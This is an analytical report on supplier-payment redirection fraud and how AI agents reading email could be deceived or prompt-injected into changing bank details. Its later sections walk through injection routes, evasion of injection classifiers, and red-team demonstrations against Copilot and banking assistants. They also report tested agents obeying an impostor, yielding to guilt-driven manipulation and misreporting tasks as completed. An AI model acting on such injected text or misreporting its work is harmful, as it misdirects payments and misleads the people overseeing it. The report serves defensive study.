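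These figures measure use. The regulator calls the service "a significant success story in preventing fraud" but supports this with the number of checks, not an estimate of the fraud they prevented. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the value of scams in which victims authorise the payment themselves was about 21% lower over Faster Payments after October 2024 than in 2023, but it was studying new rules on refunds to consumers. The largest banks had introduced name checks from 2020, covering about 90% of transactions, so Frontier Economics concluded that much of the checks' effect had probably come before its study period.

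According to UK Finance, losses from invoice and mandate scams fell by 36% for business accounts and 47% for personal ones between 2020 and 2025. The number of business cases fell by a third, while the average loss per case barely changed. Name checks could produce that pattern, since they either stop a payment or let all of it through. But the largest banks started making these checks in 2020, the first year with comparable data, so there is no clean baseline from before the checks.

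The largest reported reduction in fraud comes from the Netherlands and has the weakest support. *Faster and safer payments*, by the European consumer organisation BEUC, states that the checks reduced Dutch fraud cases by "up to 81%". RegTech Analyst's *Verification of Payee* relays a claim from the software company Tietoevry Banking that they cut fraud of all causes by 81% and misdirected payments by 67%. BEUC's figure is a maximum for some cases, while Tietoevry's is an overall reduction, which a vendor has reason to prefer. *IBAN-name check*, by the consulting firm Strategy&, reports that one Dutch bank noticed significantly less domestic invoice fraud after it introduced the check, along with a shift of fraudulent transactions to cross-border payments. This is only one bank's experience, but criminals plausibly moved to accounts the check did not cover. The EU-wide requirement should bring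 some of those accounts under the check.

Survey evidence from Latvia is encouraging. In February 2026, 68% of the population had noticed the name check, and half of those people said that it or a similar service had helped prevent incorrect transfers. However, these may include transfers with mistyped account numbers as well as fraud, and people's recollections cannot separate the two.

False alarms limit the value of the warnings. In the first month of the French service, 80% of about 180 million checks produced a full or partial match, according to Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee*. Nearly all of the remaining 36 million or so must have been honest payments, perhaps to companies whose trading name differs from their legal one. A clerk who sees such warnings every week may stop taking them seriously. A firm can make mismatches unusual by correcting its suppliers' names in the master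 file.

A fraudulent account can also pass a name check, because a different company can have the same name as the supplier. Rimasauskas's accounts were in the manufacturer's name, so payments to them might well have passed.

### What Nacha has required since 2026

Nacha, which governs the ACH network, now requires American businesses that use the network to pay suppliers to look for this fraud. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* says the requirement took effect in two phases. The first began on 20 March 2026 and covered every bank that sends ACH payments for customers, along with businesses and payment processors that had originated at least 6 million payments in 2023. It also covered the largest receiving banks, about 175 institutions with roughly 70% of the volume received, according to American Banker's *New Nacha fraud rules to take effect in 2026*. The second phase removed the volume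 thresholds on 19 June, so the rules now apply to small businesses too.

Each of these organisations must have risk-based procedures "reasonably intended to identify" payments that are unauthorised or that someone authorised under false pretenses, and must review them at least once a year. Nacha's definition of false pretenses covers inducing a payment by misrepresenting one's identity, one's authority to act for someone else, or the ownership of the receiving account. This includes a false change of bank details, but not scams involving fake or poor-quality goods.

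Nacha's rules do not require a callback or any other particular procedure, though Nacha mentions controls on changes to suppliers' payment information as an option for paying businesses. A business may take only basic precautions where it judges the risk to be low, but it must do some monitoring. It does not have to check payments before they go out, although Nacha acknowledges that early checks offer the best chance of stopping fraud. Some banks describe the duty more strictly. Fidelity Bank's *Nacha Fraud Monitoring Phase 2* (2026) tells customers that they "must validate payment instructions" and have strong procedures for account changes.

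The larger change may be that receiving banks have a role in fraud monitoring for the first time (Nacha, 2026). A receiving bank can see an account's age, usual balance and past payments. If $48,000 from a manufacturer arrives in a consumer's two-week-old account, the bank can delay access to the money while it investigates, or send it back. The rules do not require the bank to review a payment before crediting the account, and they do not change how liability is divided between the parties. The FBI's latest annual figures cover 2025, so they cannot show whether the rules have reduced losses.

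### What treasury staff think of the controls

The best figures on how well callbacks and dual control work are opinions from a survey. The Association for Financial Professionals asked respondents which measures against BEC their organisations had implemented and how effective they considered them.

| Measure | Organisations using it | Rated "very effective" |
|---|---|---|
| Calling an authorised contact on a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
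| Policies to verify changes to invoices, bank details and contacts | 96% | 58% |
| Ban on starting payments from emails or similar messages | 91% | 53% |
| Senior sign-off above a threshold | 94% | 52% |
| Passcodes known only to the two parties to a wire | 42% | 52% |
| Training staff to identify fraudulent emails | 96% | 42% |

Callbacks received the highest rating. Besides the respondents who gave them the top score, 31% called them effective, 6% somewhat effective, and almost none ineffective. Training staff to recognise fraudulent emails was rated noticeably lower, which fits the cases above, where the email came from the supplier's real mailbox and had few signs of fraud.

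The ratings come from treasury staff, who often run these controls and may not hear of every failure. They also describe policies, and staff may not make every call a policy requires. The survey's loss figures cover every kind of payments fraud, so they don't show how well callbacks work. A fair test would compare similar firms that do and do not make callbacks. With 94% using them, a survey of 465 people would include only about 28 organisations that don't, too few for a useful comparison.

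### How callbacks fail

The simplest failure is that nobody makes the call. Requests often arrive with a deadline, and an employee who has called the same supplier five times about genuine changes may see little point in a sixth call. BOK Financial wants firms to make the callback routine and auditable, so that staff do not have to decide each time whether a request looks suspicious. Software can help by blocking the use of a new account number until a second person has entered the details of the call. This block would have stopped the change that someone entered before treasury could confirm it. An agent with access to the master file would need the same block. When someone asks to skip the procedure because a payment is urgent, the firm should refuse and examine the request more closely.

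A callback can also reach the wrong person if a fraudster has already persuaded the firm to change the supplier's phone number on file. The clerk may then follow every step correctly and still call the fraudster. The FBI's advice to verify changes to contact information as well as bank details addresses this weakness. A firm should confirm a new phone number by calling the old one, and keep the old one on record. If a request for a new bank account comes soon after a change of contact details, the firm should check with a second known person at the supplier or call a number from the original contract.

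Fraudsters also impersonate people by phone. Among organisations that experienced payments fraud in 2025, 30% were targeted by fraudulent phone calls and 7% named deepfake attempts, which include cloned voices, as a source of fraud. Some callers posed as suppliers and asked accounts payable to change the supplier's bank details. Recognising the voice on an incoming call is therefore weak evidence of who is calling. BOK Financial tells staff who receive a call from someone claiming to be their bank to hang up and call back on a published number. This also works for suppliers, because a cloned voice is much less useful to a criminal when the firm places the call and reaches the supplier's real employee.

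For large wires, a firm and its supplier can also agree on a passcode in advance and never put it in an email. Fewer than half of the surveyed organisations do this. About 6% of the ratings for passcodes were "not very effective" or worse, while almost no one rated callbacks that low.

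## Which parts of the fraud carry over from people to agents?

Payment redirection fraud works only if the reader accepts a false account number and can get it into the payment process. An agent that reads email can do both. Unlike a clerk, it is also vulnerable to prompt injection. Researchers have mostly tested agents on other kinds of email, such as phishing links and requests for a reply, so their results are only indirect evidence of how agents handle changed bank details.

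### The threat model

A threat model sets out what a system has to protect, who might attack it and what the attacker can do. The invented firm mainly has to protect the supplier's account number in the vendor master file, but also the judgement of the employees who approve changes.

The attacker is an outsider with no login to the firm's systems and no access to the agent's settings. They can send emails and attachments from a lookalike address or the supplier's hijacked mailbox, and may know the invoice number and the names of the people involved. Dishonest employees are a separate problem, since they may not need to deceive an agent.

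According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an attacker needs a way to influence the system (a "source") and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context (a "sink"). In the invented firm, the mailbox is the source, and a tool that edits supplier records would be the sink.

The agent also has to keep track of which text it can trust. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, class the developer's and user's prompts as trusted and whatever the tools return as untrusted. The model receives both in a single context. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that an inbox is both a resource the agent needs permission to read and a source of text from strangers. They propose checking, each time the agent uses a tool, whose authority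 it is using and where the content that prompted the action came from.

The second check matters because a false account number looks routine once it is in the vendor master file. The best time to ask where the number came from is when the agent proposes the change.

Dividing the work among several agents adds another handover. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) warns that agents may accept instructions or summaries from other agents without verifying their authority. An agent that prepares payments might treat a note from the mail-reading agent as the firm's own information.

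### Three routes to a false payment

In plain deception, the agent treats Tuesday's email as genuine and updates the supplier's record, or prepares the update for approval. This would be the right response if the supplier really had changed banks. The lie needs no hidden instruction, so the criminal doesn't have to know that an agent will read it. The messages that criminals already send to clerks will reach agents unchanged.

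In prompt injection, the agent follows text in the email or its attachment as an instruction. The attacker can therefore try to get the agent to do something nobody at the firm requested, such as changing a supplier's record when its task was only to file invoices.

The third route, a misleading summary, works even if the agent has no access to the accounts. The agent tells an employee that the supplier has new bank details, and the employee makes the change. The claim can become more convincing if the agent shortens "an email says the supplier has changed banks" to "the supplier has changed banks".

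*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) reports a similar loss of attribution in an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Given a crude email, the model identified the claim of permission as the sender's own. Automated software then refined the email until the permission appeared to come from the assistant's owner, and the model described the owner as having "explicitly stated" it. The assistant in this test sent a reply instead of writing a summary, but an employee who read a summary with the same mistake would not know that the only evidence was an email.

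Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, considers an agent that advises a person less dangerous than one that acts alone, because the person still makes the decision. The person is less of a safeguard when they read only the agent's summary of the email.

### Why a search for instructions can miss a lie

Many defences against prompt injection look for instructions hidden in data, or train the model to ignore them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent needs to know whether the approval is real, which it cannot learn by searching the email for instructions. OpenAI similarly argues that, for filters that screen incoming text, detecting a well-developed attack is the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

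To test such filters, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of professional emails. The emails in each pair differed by one clause, which in one version claimed an authority to act that the user might not have given. Neither version used the stock phrases of prompt injection. Two of Meta's injection classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, had AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen email with the claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen neutral one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The classifiers received only the emails and not what the user had authorised, so they lacked the information needed to judge the claim. A filter given only Tuesday's email also lacks the information needed to judge a change of bank.

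An agent could disregard every claim that a supplier has changed banks, but suppliers do sometimes change banks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer a proof that some errors are unavoidable when the agent cannot verify what it reads. At the invented firm, the supplier might have changed banks and sent Tuesday's email to announce it, or a criminal in the supplier's mailbox might have sent the same email with a false account number, and the agent has no way to check which happened.

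Because the agent has the same information in both cases, it must change the account with the same probability, *p*. It therefore accepts the fraud with probability *p* and rejects the genuine change with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so even a more intelligent model can lower one only by raising the other.

The proof does not establish that such indistinguishable cases always exist. Whether they do depends on what the agent can verify. The paper mentions consulting the user and checking external records as ways to tell the cases apart. For a change of bank details, a callback also works, because the supplier can say whether the change is real.

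### Switching an action and corrupting a value

Wang and colleagues distinguish attacks by what they change. In action switching, the agent uses the wrong tool, such as one that transfers cash when the user asked for a balance check. In value corruption, which they call "parameter manipulation", the agent uses the right tool with wrong data, such as a fraudulent account number.

Progent and Melon, two of eight defences tested on agents running GPT-4o-mini, monitor what the agent does. They reduced successful action switching to nearly zero but did little against value corruption. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so its error rates are a poor guide to current products, but the reason these defences miss value corruption applies more widely. They check whether an action is allowed, so if a firm lets its agent update bank details, they treat an update with a criminal's account number as allowed.

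In these tests, injected text made the agent extract the wrong value, whereas in plain deception the agent correctly extracts the value from a false email. Another of Wang and colleagues' categories, "branch divergence", is closer to plain deception because it uses fabricated facts to lead an agent down the wrong branch of an if-then rule. "If a supplier changes banks, update its record" is a rule of that kind. The existing defences performed poorly against this attack too.

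A stricter defence would stop the agent from basing its actions on anything in an email. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 papers on defences and judged that 34 of the methods could not support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. Most invoice processing works this way, because the amount, the due date and the supplier's name come from the invoice.

### The confused deputy

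Access controls may not stop the fraud either, because of what computer scientists call the confused deputy problem. The deputy is a trusted program that has its own authority and acts on requests from others. It is "confused" when it uses that authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 paper, which recent work on agents, such as *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), cites. His example was a compiler (a program that translates code) with permission to write to the directory that held a computer company's billing records. A user without that permission gave the name of the billing file as the place to store some output, and the compiler overwrote the file.

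The invented firm's agent could make the same kind of mistake. A stranger cannot edit the vendor master file but can write to the agent, which can edit it. *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money to the wrong place?* (2026), by Eftsure, a company that sells payment security, notes that the permission check passes because the agent is supposed to have access.

Some definitions of the problem are stricter than others. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires only that injected content manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) also requires the command to come from an authenticated user who lacks permission for something the agent can access. Its example is an employee who asks for everyone's salary and gets the list because the agent can read the personnel database. This definition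 excludes payment redirection by email, since an outside fraudster is not an authenticated user. An email that only lies does not quite fit the looser definition either, because it injects no instruction. It still lets an outsider use the agent's authority, just as the same lie told to a clerk would let them use the clerk's.

Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making the compiler use the permissions of the person who called it. A language model is harder to repair, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no internal boundary between instructions and data, and advises developers to limit the harm a confused model can do. For example, he suggests that a model reading text from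 an outside party should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, an agent reading a supplier's email could not edit the firm's records, because the supplier has no right to edit them.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to subtasks that inherit more authority than they need and keep it for too long. Removing the excess authority would protect a firm whose agent only drafts invoices, since that agent never needs to change bank details. It would do less for a firm whose agent updates supplier records, because the fraudster wants the agent to use authority that its job requires.

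### How a clerk and an agent compare

**Urgency and deference.** Fraudsters hurry employees because employees are often penalized for hesitating. A November 2026 post on Schneier on Security describes attackers who got into a luxury hotel's reservations inbox, copied genuine refund requests and got fraudulent ones approved. It attributes their success to a guest-first culture that punishes hesitation. An agent has no job to lose, so one might expect it to be steadier under pressure.

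Experiments show that pressure can work on agents too. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts and let twenty researchers test them for two weeks. One researcher used guilt over a real privacy violation to extract larger and larger concessions from an agent, until it agreed to leave the chat server and stopped answering other users. Agents rejected some other attempts at manipulation. These are individual cases, so they don't establish a failure rate.

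A firm can also create the pressure itself through the agent's standing instructions. Litvak tested 11 models on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing messages written to deceive people. When the instructions prioritized avoiding delays, the models let through an average of 55% of the phishing. When the instructions prioritized security, the models let through 7% but also blocked 57% of the legitimate emails. These results suggest that an agent can behave like a rushed clerk, but they don't show whether an agent or a clerk would more readily accept an urgent change of bank details. Litvak cites failure rates of about 9% to 20% for people in phishing simulations, but those people saw different emails.

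**Memory of the supplier.** A clerk who has paid the same supplier for years may notice a request that doesn't fit. An agent has only the history its software provides, and direct evidence shows that this history affects which requests it carries out. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested three models in 300 scenarios, giving them limited authority and then sending a request that exceeded it. Without earlier exchanges, the models carried out 30% to 36% of these requests. After a series of legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 24% for the other two.

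Shapira and colleagues saw a similar effect when a stranger took the display name of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent detected the wrong account ID and refused. In a new private channel with no history, it accepted the impostor as its owner and followed orders to delete its own files.

An agent could do better than a clerk here because it can search years of invoices and messages in seconds, including those from before the clerk joined. This is an inference, and it depends on the firm giving the agent access to those records. The records would also help less against a criminal who has read the same correspondence in the supplier's mailbox.

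**Checking sender data.** An agent could presumably check the full address on every message, which busy clerks seldom do, if its software passes the data to the model. Litvak's tests show that such a check can both help and mislead. When instructed to compare the sender's domain with the domain of any links, GPT-4o-mini caught 94% of the phishing emails, compared with an average of 33% under six more general sets of instructions.

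The same check often failed when the attacker used one domain for both the address and the link, because a match doesn't show that the sender is honest. Across all 11 models, detection was 43% for 73 emails of this kind and 85% for other phishing. Litvak examined 281 of the longer answers in which models had wrongly approved such emails, and 98% correctly noted that the domains matched but treated this as evidence that the email was legitimate.

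**Consistency in following procedure.** The evidence partly favours agents. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested three models on email threads that combined an authorised internal task with an unauthorised message to an outsider. Without an explicit rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user stated that external messages needed approval, the rate dropped to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

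Clerks may be harder to improve than agents. Litvak cites a study by Rozema and Davis of 12,511 employees, in which anti-phishing training produced no statistically significant drop in clicks. An agent presumably would not tire of requesting callbacks, even for a supplier whose last five changes were genuine. However, in several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system did not match the report. A firm therefore shouldn't accept an agent's note that someone made the call unless a separate record confirms it.

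The comparison between people and agents on volume is entirely inferred. An agent can check the hundredth email of the day as carefully as the first, which a tired clerk may not do. But if it handles ten times as many requests as a clerk with the same error rate, it makes ten times as many mistakes. Its speed also removes the accidental safeguard of delay. If a clerk doesn't reach Tuesday's email until Thursday, a colleague or the supplier has two days to notice something wrong, whereas an agent might change the payment account within a minute.

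**Correlated failure.** Clerks at different firms have different habits, so an email that deceives one may fail with another. There is much less variety among firms that use the same agent with the same settings. Failures appear to carry over even between different models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian refined emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6, then tried them unchanged on three other models, which acted on 63% to 93% of them. Identical agents would presumably fail together at least as often, but the experiment did not test this.

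Two firms using the same model may still differ widely in how vulnerable their agents are. In Litvak's tests, GPT-4o-mini let through anywhere from under 1% to 97% of phishing emails, depending on its instructions. Within one firm, dual control may add little if the agent that enters a change and the agent that approves it run on the same model, because they could share the same weaknesses. But a developer who fixes a weakness can update every copy of the agent, which is much faster than retraining thousands of clerks.

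### An old fraud or a new class of risk?

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI". OpenAI also compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and limits what the worker can give away. Surapani and colleagues say that none of the security principles they apply to agents is new.

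Critics think that comparing prompt injection to scams against people understates the difference. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", was unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder called that comparison misleading. David C describes prompt injection as a new class of vulnerability, because a language model does not separate instructions from data as a database can.

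In their January 2026 essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that people have instincts, social experience, workplace procedures and a reflex to stop when something feels wrong, and that current models are "far more gullible than people". They offer no experiment to support this, and they may overestimate people. Employees at Google and Facebook had all these defences and still sent Rimasauskas more than $120 million. OpenAI, which sells agents, expects that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist social engineering better than a person, but that forecast is weak evidence about the models firms use now.

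The view that this is an old fraud with a new reader is largely right about plain deception, because Tuesday's email could deceive even a model that never followed a stranger's instructions. The new risk is that one message could deceive many nearly identical agents.

Prompt injection has less in common with fraud against people. A clerk who obeys a fraudster impersonating the chief executive is mistaken about who is giving the order, but an agent may act on text in a stranger's invoice just because it reads as an instruction. Training clerks to recognise impostors does not address that weakness. Still, either attack can put a false account number in the vendor master file, and a callback to the supplier would expose it in both cases.

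## What have public demonstrations against finance assistants shown?

Since 2024, security researchers have published several attacks on assistants that handle company email, bank accounts or purchases. The five demonstrations below all took place under controlled conditions, and nobody lost money. Each one shows that an attack was possible against a particular system at a particular time. Researchers tend to publish the attempts that work, so demonstrations can't show how often an attack would succeed, and benchmarks are better suited to measuring that.

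### Copilot and the supplier's bank details

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Outlook, Word and Microsoft's other office programs. It answers employees' questions using material they can access, including emails from outsiders. Michael Bargury presented several attacks on Copilot at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. He is a former Microsoft security architect who co-founded Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. One of the attacks involved a supplier's bank account, and Zenity's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* credits it to Tamir Ishay Sharbat.

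The researchers only had to send an employee an email and needed no access to any account at the target company. When the employee asked Copilot for the supplier's bank details, it gave the attacker's details and cited a reputable file as the source. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, later added the attack to ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

Accounts of the attack differ on how the email misled Copilot, and the difference affects which defences would help. *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine,’* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes an email that presented the attacker's bank details as the supplier's, which would be plain deception. Copilot then found and repeated those details. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes a prompt injection that also manipulated the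 citation. Zenity's account is probably more reliable on this point, since its researchers built the attack.

Bargury said the research had found that Copilot already had ten separate safeguards, which scanned its inputs, its outputs and many steps in between (Schwartz, 2024, *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*). Phillip Misner, Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response, said the company appreciated the research and was working with Bargury to address the vulnerabilities.

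The demonstration does not prove that a firm with ordinary payment controls would have lost money. Copilot did not make a payment, so an employee would have had to act on its answer. At the invented firm, a wrong answer from Copilot would not change the vendor master file.

The risk is greater if a clerk uses Copilot to check an email about a new bank account, because Copilot may search the same mailbox that holds the email. The clerk might then read the same claim twice and believe they had verified the change. Opening the cited file could expose the fraud, since Bargury said the citation still pointed to valid information.

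### What Microsoft has changed since 2024

In 2024, Bargury said that Microsoft's security software, Defender, could not detect an attack like this. Defender now has a filter for prompt injection in incoming email. According to Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), a notice to administrators, the filter quarantines high-confidence cases before an AI assistant can process them. It is on by default for organisations with Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5 licences, and Microsoft scheduled its general release for early October 2026.

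Firms often receive invoices in a shared mailbox, so accounts payable departments may need to check that the filter covers theirs. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) points out that Copilot can read any shared mailbox the employee has delegated access to, and recommends a Plan 2 licence for those that receive outside email.

The notice lists attempts to steal information, discover an assistant's tools or expose its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). A false claim that a supplier has changed banks does none of these things, so the filter may well miss it. However, Defender has separate checks for BEC.

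Another new control stops Copilot from using email from outside the organisation in its answers. It has been in public preview since July 2026, with general release planned for late January 2027, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026). An administrator has to turn it on, according to Microsoft's notice about the change. It also covers messages that arrived before then.

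This control should work better against false bank details because it does not have to detect that they are false. With the block in place, Copilot could answer a question about a supplier's account only from internal material. The block would also exclude genuine supplier emails, which could make Copilot much less useful to accounts payable. A firm can limit the block to selected employees.

Microsoft (2025) says it also tries to limit the harm from prompt injections it fails to stop, for example by having users approve and send the emails that Copilot drafts in Outlook. Such approval can stop an unwanted email from going out, but it does not protect an employee who copies a wrong account number from a chat answer, because there is nothing to approve.

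Researchers have continued to find related flaws in Copilot. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported EchoLeak, a flaw that could expose company data after an attacker sent a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, by the security company Permiso, describes how Copilot's email summaries could include a false security alert written by an attacker. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, was the most likely to include the alert, while the chat pane in Outlook generally included it less often. Permiso reported the problem on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft finished releasing the fix on 11 March.

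In August 2026, Microsoft patched another prompt injection flaw, which allowed data theft through a specially made link, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). Microsoft said in February that it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviours others had reported. This general statement about its mitigations doesn't establish whether the 2024 attack on bank details would still work.

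### A phishing message inside a bank's app

In April 2026, Blue41, which sells monitoring for AI agents, published its test of an assistant at a large European bank. Customers could use the assistant in the bank's app to ask about their accounts. Without access to a customer's phone or account, the researchers sent that customer €0.02, with text in the description field that the assistant would later read.

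When the customer asked a routine question about recent transactions, the assistant displayed a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. The message could include real transaction details, and it appeared inside the bank's app, where customers have less reason to be suspicious than in an email inbox.

The bank already had guardrails against prompt injection, but they did not flag the transfer description as an attack. Blue41 argues that filters that check only the text miss some attacks, because the danger depends on what the assistant does with it. A transfer description may look harmless until the assistant uses it to write an answer.

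Blue41 and the bank discussed several remedies: giving the assistant less transaction text, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in its answers, and monitoring for unusual behaviour. Blue41 says it tested the bank's fixes with the bank and confirmed that they resolved the vulnerability. It does not say which remedies the bank adopted, so other banks cannot tell which measure worked. The omission frustrated Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection".

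The test did not show that customers would have lost money, because a customer would still have had to follow the link and enter their details. A reader on the forum Hacker News raised this objection, and the Blue41 author posting as tvissers (2026), in *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent*, agreed that the attack was "not a one-click account takeover". But tvissers added that the customer would not need to ask about the suspicious transfer, since any question that made the assistant retrieve recent transactions could bring up the text. Blue41 gives no success rate, and it sells a product for the agent monitoring it recommends.

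Phishing a bank customer is different from redirecting a supplier payment, but Blue41's test is relevant to firms that connect agents to their bank records. An agent that matches incoming payments to invoices, as accounting staff do, would read the reference the payer writes on each payment. It would therefore read text from outsiders even if it had no access to email. This is an inference, since Blue41 tested a bank's customer assistant and not accounting software.

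### A takeover of a business banking session

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a more serious flaw in the assistant at the security company's business bank, which it does not name. The assistant could look up account data and take actions such as adding a payee. The researchers tested it on their own account with ordinary customer access.

The title refers to cross-site scripting (XSS), a long-known web flaw that lets an outsider's code run in a visitor's browser as if it were part of a trusted site. The assistant's answers could carry such code into the bank's web page, which the researchers demonstrated with a customer's uploaded invoice and with the references on small bank transfers. The code could then act within the customer's logged-in session.

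In the test, the code retrieved only the user's email address. Positive Security concluded that the only remaining barrier to emptying the account was multi-factor authentication, which asks for more proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Positive Security did not try to bypass it or move any money out.

Positive Security reported the flaw to the bank on 13 July 2026 and sent a reminder two days later. The bank replied within minutes and said that afternoon that the flaw should be fixed. A quick retest indicated that the web page now displayed the assistant's answers as text instead of running them as code. The bank had thought that users could exploit the flaw only against themselves, until Positive Security explained how the code could come from someone else.

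The fix addresses the most dangerous outcome, in which the browser runs code in the assistant's answers, but an outsider could still use text in an invoice to influence what the assistant says or does. Whether that would cause harm depends on the assistant's tools and the bank's other checks.

The evidence for the bank transfer version is weaker than for the invoice version. The researchers were wary of sending too many test payments through a live banking system, so in their video they repeated some of the instructions in the customer's question. The video therefore does not prove that the references alone would have been enough. The invoice version required the customer to upload the file and ask the assistant to add the payee, which is a plausible request from someone with bills to pay.

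That request is also close to the main risk of payment redirection. An assistant might save a false account number from an invoice as the supplier's, even without prompt injection or a web flaw. Positive Security did not report testing this.

### An assistant in the hands of an intruder

In August 2026, the email security company Barracuda published *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat*, which describes an exercise in which an intruder used Copilot rather than deceiving it. The exercise begins after the intruder has hijacked an employee's mailbox. From there, the researchers gained access to the chief executive's mailbox and used Copilot to look for financial correspondence. Copilot found a $247,500 wire transfer awaiting final approval.

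In the simulation, the finance team then received a request from the chief executive's real address to change the recipient's bank details. The team changed them and sent the money to the attacker's account. Copilot had also helped write the request in the chief executive's usual style.

Copilot responds to whoever is logged in, and here the intruder was logged in as the chief executive. It retrieved real information and drafted the email the intruder requested, so the intruder didn't have to give it false information or hidden instructions. The finance staff were deceived by executive impersonation, which criminals already used before such assistants existed.

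Barracuda reports no response from Microsoft. There was no obvious flaw to patch, because the chief executive's account already had permission to read those messages. Excluding outside email from Copilot's answers would not have prevented the fraud, since the final request came from inside the company. The main technical defence is to keep the intruder out of the mailbox or detect them quickly.

Barracuda concludes that assistants make intruders faster and more effective but do not give them new privileges. This is plausible, because an intruder with little time can use an assistant to search months of correspondence in seconds. Barracuda did not publish a comparison with an intruder working without an assistant, so the exercise does not show how much time the assistant saved. The payment was also part of a simulation, so someone had presumably planted it for the intruder to find.

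The simulated finance team changed the details without phoning anyone, so the exercise doesn't show that an assistant helps a criminal get past a callback either. The intruder could intercept an email asking the chief executive to confirm. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that the researchers recommend secondary verification for financial transactions. A callback to the payee could have exposed the false account.

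### A valid signature on a manipulated choice

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for purchases that AI agents make for users. It records the user's approval in digitally signed documents called mandates. An intent mandate records what the user wants, a cart mandate fixes the product and price, and a payment mandate authorises the transfer. A digital signature lets others check that the holder of a particular cryptographic key signed a document and that nobody has changed it since.

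In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (January 2026) tested whether these signatures protect a user whose agent has been manipulated. They built a shopping service with four agents running on Gemini-2.5-Flash, an older and relatively lightweight Google model. They used synthetic data and ran each test ten times, always with a request for outdoor basketball shoes.

In one test, the attacker was a merchant who could write product descriptions but had no access to signatures, payment credentials or payment systems. Without an attack, the agent's rankings matched the request. When the merchant manipulated the descriptions, the agent ranked the merchant's product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly conflicted with what the user wanted.

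Another test covered privacy rather than payments. The attacker, a user of the service, tried to obtain other customers' information. The system exposed another user's data in two of the ten trials and partly attempted to access such data in three more.

The signatures remained valid because the manipulation happened before anyone signed. A valid signature on a cart shows who approved it and that its contents are unchanged, but not that the agent compared the products fairly or that the user would have chosen the same product with better information.

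The same limitation would apply to a signed supplier payment. Suppose the invented firm's finance director digitally signs Friday's $48,000 transfer to the account number from Tuesday's fraudulent email. The bank can verify the signature and confirm that nobody has altered the amount or the account number, but the money still goes to the criminal. To find the error, someone has to check where the account number came from before the director signs.

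Debi and colleagues recommend screening outside content before the model reads it and using separate software to check sensitive actions. That software could refuse a request for customer data unless the request matched the logged-in user, regardless of the model's output. The researchers attacked a system they had built themselves, so Google had no live service to repair.

The test measured product rankings, not completed purchases. In the version of AP2 the researchers used, the user still had to approve the cart and the payment, so a user who noticed the wrong product could refuse it. The data leak may have come more from how the researchers built their service than from a weakness in the protocol. Ten trials also give only rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 69% to 100% for ten successes out of ten, and about 3% to 56% for two out of ten.

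### How the demonstrations compare

| System | Access needed | Result | Money redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot, 2024 | Ability to email an employee | Employee saw the wrong bank details | None |
| European bank's assistant, 2026 | Ability to send the customer a small transfer | Customer saw a phishing message | None |
| Business bank's assistant, 2026 | Ability to supply an invoice or payment reference | Outside code could act in the customer's banking session | None |
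| Copilot in a hijacked mailbox, 2026 | Control of an employee's mailbox | Intruder found a pending payment and deceived finance staff | $247,500, in a simulation |
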